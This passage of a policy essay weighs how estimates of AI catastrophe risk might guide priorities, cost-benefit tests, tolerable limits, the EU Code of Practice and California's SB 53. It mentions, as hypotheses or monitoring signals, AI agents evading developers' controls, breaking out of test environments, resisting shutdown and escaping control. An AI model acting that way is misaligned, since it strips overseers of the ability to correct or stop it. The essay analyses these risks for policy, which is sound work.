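The wording comes first because readers can use it to catch mistakes that the organisers have missed, as critics of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* did when they found the error over the panel's 23%. The details of selection matter for a similar reason. Grace complains in her FAQ that a larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), had a response rate of 4%, did not make clear how its population was chosen, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs a competing survey, so readers may want to check her complaints, but they can't do that when details are missing.

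Individuals can reasonably be expected to provide these details. Irving could make his coin-toss estimate far more informative by adding the date and conditions he has in mind, such as "by 2050, if companies carry on as they are".

Some details should stay private, and tiered disclosure can protect them without hiding everything else. The public would get the minimum described above. Researchers who promise not to identify anyone would get the individual answers without names, so that they could look for groups with similar views or try other ways of combining the answers. Details that might help an attacker would go only to a few vetted reviewers, who would say publicly whether the total follows from the inputs and whether the modellers left out any scenario. Survey organisers could also ask respondents for separate permission to publish their individual answers and to include them in a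 combined figure. If the summit's organisers had asked for both, they might have been able to publish a median for everyone who answered.

The public would still have to trust the reviewers, who could check the arithmetic and the omissions but not whether an expert who answered 20% should have answered 5%. A company could also call embarrassing material dangerous to get it into the most restricted tier, so the reviewers, not the company, would have to decide what belongs there. Delays need a different remedy. For example, before sending the first invitation, the organisers could set a date by which they will release the main figures, even if the paper is not finished.

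## Using the estimates in policy judgements

Governments have to decide about AI before the experts agree, because leaving things as they are is also a decision. The disagreement matters more for some uses of the estimates than for others. A very rough probability is often enough for setting priorities or choosing what to monitor. Officials need a better estimate to weigh an expensive measure against the risk it would remove, and an even better one to enforce a numerical limit on risk.

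### Setting priorities

Officials deciding whether AI deserves more attention than pandemics or nuclear war need to know which risk is bigger, and they can often get that right with poor estimates. If one risk is estimated to be 100 times as large as another, the order stays the same even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of five in opposite directions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts thought extinction was far more likely than the superforecasters did, yet both groups put AI first when they divided extra money among the risks.

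A new funder may achieve more by supporting work on a smaller risk than on the largest one if thousands of people already work on the largest and only a few dozen on the smaller. Comparing the two risks also requires estimates that describe the same kind of event, and many published figures do not.

### Weighing costs against risk

A measure is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Suppose the loss would be $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a measure would remove 1% of the risk. If *p* is 0.1%, the measure is worth up to

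0.001 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 billion

and if *p* is 10%, it is worth up to $100 billion. The justified spending differs by a factor of 100, just as the probabilities do. Some measures still pass under both. Here are two invented ones:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Net benefit if *p* is 10% | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $0.5 billion | 2% | +$1.5 billion | +$199.5 billion | 0.025% |
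| Strict limits on AI development | $300 billion | 10% | −$290 billion | +$700 billion | 3% |

The last column is *C*/(*r* × *L*), the probability at which a measure just pays for itself. Officials considering incident reporting only have to judge whether the probability is above 0.025%, so they don't have to choose between 0.1% and 10%. For the strict limits the threshold is 3%, which lies between those two estimates, so the dispute between experts matters a great deal.

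The loss can matter as much as the probability. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, so the deaths of a tenth of humanity would count as a loss of over $8,000 trillion. With that loss, the strict limits would break even at a probability of less than 0.04%, and the superforecasters' median of 2.13% for such a catastrophe by 2100 would easily justify them. But regulators derive the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks, and it is doubtful whether that value can be scaled to a loss some 70 times the world's yearly output. If *L* also includes everyone who might ever be born, it is so large that even a minute probability justifies any cost. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that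 even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

There is even less evidence about *r*. Saeri and colleagues report average probabilities of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities of 21.5% without extra countermeasures and 12% with them. These imply an *r* of 44%, but for a loosely defined package of policies. A measure can also increase the risk, which would make *r* negative. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, though they leave the argument for another essay. If the strict limits were equally likely to reduce the risk by 10% or increase it by 10%, *r* would average zero, and no probability of catastrophe would justify their cost.

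In this rule, *p* should be the probability of catastrophe without the measure. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The probability of an impact is then close to zero, but someone still has to deflect it. The reader doubts that AI has a baseline "without any safety work", because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. That is a serious problem for estimating the risk without any such work, but less serious for judging a single measure, since the baseline is then the world with everything else that companies and governments would do.

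### Accepting risk for faster growth

Slowing AI down may also mean giving up economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, calculates how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. The planner has two options. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year, as it has in the past. In the other, AI systems take over the important decisions. Everyone then dies at once with probability *p*, and otherwise consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year forever.

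The planner adds up human well-being over all future years, counting each year about 3% less than the one before. Call the total *W*₀ without a takeover and *W*₁ with a takeover that goes well. Extinction counts as zero, so the planner accepts the gamble if (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀. The highest acceptable risk is

*p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁

The well-being from a level of consumption *C*, measured in multiples of what people need to survive, is

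*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

The number θ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the answer depends on it enormously:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One passage in the paper gives the baseline result as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table and discussion show that this is a slip.)

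The baseline limit is low because well-being has a ceiling when θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5 it can never exceed 2, however rich people become. The published results imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence, which gives a well-being of 1.99. Even limitless growth could then raise well-being by only about half a percent, which justifies very little risk of extinction. But 47,000 is far too high for the average person alive today. With a starting point of 100 times subsistence, the same formula gives a limit of about 6%, more than twenty times the published one.

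The acceptable risk changes by a factor of about 40,000 between θ = 1 and θ = 2. Economists can estimate θ from the way people save and take risks, and most of their estimates are above 1. Whether a number that describes individual choices also applies to the survival of the species is partly an ethical question, and Growiec and Prettner ask for caution on this point. Their planner also has no middle option, such as developing AI more slowly or using it to speed up growth while people stay in charge. They also leave out the lives that AI might save by curing diseases, and counting them would raise the acceptable risk. For these reasons, a government could not adopt the 0.28% as a safety limit.

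Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. But 87.5% is the value of removing the whole risk, and the paper does not estimate how much of it a given amount of research would remove. The conclusion depends on that effect, but it is still plausible, because current spending is such a tiny share of world output that even a small reduction in risk could justify more.

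### Tolerable limits

Nuclear and industrial safety regulators use numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one accident in 10,000 years of operation. British safety regulators regard a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. They regard a chance of 1 in a million as low enough to need little further action. Between those two levels, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

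If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, each person's risk is about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, assuming a constant rate. That is half the limit, but about 50 times the level that needs little further action. Under British nuclear standards, an operator would therefore have to keep reducing the risk even at the less worried group's estimate. The comparison also favours AI, because regulators usually demand lower probabilities for accidents that kill many people at once.

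Nobody could check whether an AI company met such a limit, though setting one would be easy. A nuclear inspector can examine records of pump and valve failures and follow the calculation from there. The AI estimates just compared run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 a year, so with a limit of 1 in 10,000, a company would pass or fail depending on whose estimate the inspector used. To enforce that limit, a regulator would need estimates reliable to within a factor of two or three. Estimates of extinction risk from AI are far less reliable than that, though estimates of narrower harms, such as losses from a familiar kind of cyberattack, may come closer.

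Regulators can instead limit something they can measure, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Threshold networks are meant to connect such measurements to a probability of intolerable risk. States can also ban something outright rather than manage its risk, and Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples. Neither approach requires calculating a probability for each case, but somebody still has to decide what limit to set or what to ban, which involves a rough judgement of the danger.

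### What the law requires

Working groups led by Yoshua Bengio and other specialists drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapter on safety and security describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the European Commission was to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

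Companies that sign the code agree to model each serious risk from a new AI model and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For both tasks they must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines, without naming a method, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Jackson and colleagues add that specialists have not agreed on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had fallen short.

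A company may express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", in combinations such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or in ranges of percentages and euros. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and produce estimates that nobody can compare. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been. If the company finds the risk unacceptable by these criteria, it must not go ahead.

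The code also uses forecasting more directly, by requiring companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a probability distribution and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. This is a sensible use of forecasts because the answer will usually be known within a few years, and the regulator can then see which companies forecast well.

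California took a different approach in its law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

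- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition contains no probability, so "material" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish their approach, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Since nobody can show what the true probability is, that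 exception would probably protect most honest estimates, including very low ones.

Estimates of extinction risk have little bearing on whether a model meets SB 53's threshold, which is millions of times lower than the death of a tenth of humanity. LEAP's median estimate is a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by the end of 2050, and its definition of such a disaster, which 50 deaths would satisfy, is much closer to the law's threshold. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is absurd can therefore still have good reason to support the law.

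In the findings that open the act, California's legislators refer to "concern" that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, but do not rely on a probability of catastrophe. Individual officials sometimes quote one. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15% and described herself as an optimist, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Her remark shows what she believed, but not that a government based a rule on the number.

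### Choosing what to monitor

Monitoring is worth paying for if the results could change a decision. Suppose officials can adopt only one of the two invented measures, and think the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If they had to choose now, they would adopt strict limits, for an average net benefit of $205 billion. If they could first find out which probability was right, they would adopt incident reporting at 0.1% and strict limits at 10%, for an average net benefit of about $351 billion. The information would therefore be worth up to about $146 billion, and it would still be worth a lot if the officials' initial odds were somewhat wrong.

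No real indicator is that informative, and the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration found no question whose answer was likely to bring the two sides much closer. But an indicator can be useful without settling the dispute about extinction. For example, repeated incidents of AI agents evading their developers' controls could justify stricter testing, regardless of what they imply about the risk of extinction by 2100.

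Incident reporting has support among specialists too. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranked highest, with between 70% and 91% agreeing that they would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Risk assessments and outside audits before release also ranked high. Agreement that a measure works is less informative than an estimate of *r*, since experts could call a measure effective whether it removes 1% of the risk or half of it, though 1% may be enough to justify a cheap measure.

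California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. Officials can run this system without estimating the probability of catastrophe, but they need at least a rough estimate to decide in advance how many incidents of what kind should lead to tougher rules.

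### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on probabilities of extinction, because the forecasters cannot justify those probabilities to someone who doubts them. They do not object to research on AI forecasting, or to companies using forecasts.

An insurer can justify a driver's premium by pointing to how often similar drivers have accidents. Insurers may disagree about which drivers are similar, but that might change the estimated risk by only about 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

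Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have a theory that connects such an impact to things they have seen. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a theory that connects today's AI incidents to human extinction in this way.

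The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they differ by orders of magnitude. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI system accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

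They also argue that a track record cannot show who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

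Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they conclude that such exaggeration is impossible to detect. The numbers are so large because most of the questions are about events that are not rare, on which the two forecasters agree. An organiser could ask only about rare events. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a one-in-a-million chance, and the second forecaster gives each a 1% chance, he expects ten of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. The main difficulty is finding 1,000 rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to matter.

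In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. But they leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that only people who want restrictions have to prove their case. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so it is risky to assume that all their errors make risk estimates too high.

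The most persuasive part of the essay is about what governments owe the people they regulate. A rule against releasing AI models openly, for instance, would hurt some companies and researchers much more than others. A government has to give those people reasons they could reasonably accept. "Half of the experts said 5% or more" is a poor reason if the experts can't explain where the 5% comes from, even when that number happens to be right.

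Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related objection in a CNN report published by Scripps News in 2026. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong, or they become like religious arguments. If humanity is still here in ten years, that will not refute a forecast that gave extinction a 10% chance, because the forecast also gave survival a 90% chance.

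Her objection is strongest against predictions that don't specify how the catastrophe would happen. In the same report, Nate Soares says he worries less about AI seizing existing nuclear weapons than about a system that could start from almost nothing and develop its own, or something more advanced. If humans can't imagine the method, no evidence about present weapons or laboratories can count against it. Other researchers make testable claims, such as that AI systems will resist being switched off or will help a novice make a dangerous virus. Tests of these claims can show that a step in the argument is wrong, but they can't show that the final probability is wrong.

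The demand that estimates be falsifiable also counts against very low ones. The clearest evidence against a very low estimate would be a catastrophe, which would come too late to be of use. Governments cannot avoid this problem by waiting for scientific proof, just as they cannot when they decide how much to spend on deterring a war.

### Deciding without a reliable number

A policy decision still depends on the probability of catastrophe when nobody states one. A government that rejects the incident reporting in the table acts as if that probability were below 0.025%, unless it disputes the other figures or has a different objection, such as a right that the measure would violate. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they write that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism at roughly 0.015%.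 They also call restrictions on AI development unnecessary. Someone who couldn't tell whether the risk was 0.001% or 10% would have no basis for that claim, and a reader made a similar point in a comment below the essay.

Opponents of restrictions can argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That rule is reasonable when the government can correct its mistake later, but it is less convincing for extinction, which nobody can correct. A government that always waits for proof has in effect decided that an unnecessary restriction is worse than an unprevented catastrophe, and it should have to defend that decision too.

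A risk can also justify action when nobody knows its exact size. People fit smoke alarms without calculating the chance of a fire, because alarms are cheap and the chance is obviously not negligible. For incident reporting, the estimates of concerned experts and most of their critics would all lead to the same decision. This argument doesn't justify strict limits on development, which would not be worthwhile if the risk were 0.1%. It also fails if the probability might really be one in a billion, so its supporters have to show that the risk is more than negligible. Evidence that some steps towards disaster are already happening, such as AI agents breaking out of their test environments, helps show this without giving a percentage.

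Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against alarm in the Scripps News report by pointing out that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials. Tighter control of dangerous materials could be one such policy. It would protect people from terrorists with or without AI, so a government can justify it without settling any dispute about superintelligence.

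But choosing only policies that help when the risk is negligible favours inaction when the risk is high. In the invented example, incident reporting gains a government $1.5 billion if the probability is 0.1%, but leaves it about $500 billion worse off than strict limits would if the probability is 10%. Strict limits leave it about $292 billion worse off than reporting would if the probability is 0.1%. A government that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should therefore choose strict limits, even though their costs exceed their benefits at the lower probability. If the limits cost $500 billion instead of $300 billion, the same rule would favour reporting. "Doing tolerably well across the range" can thus mean quite different policies, and a government has to say which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

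A government could also adopt the cheap measures now, prepare the expensive ones, and publish a list of findings that would bring the expensive ones into force. The people who would bear the costs could then dispute the list in advance, and a rule triggered by an observed event would be easier to justify to them than one based on a survey median. This would answer much of the objection about legitimacy. The approach would fail, however, if the first clear sign of danger came from a system that people could no longer stop.
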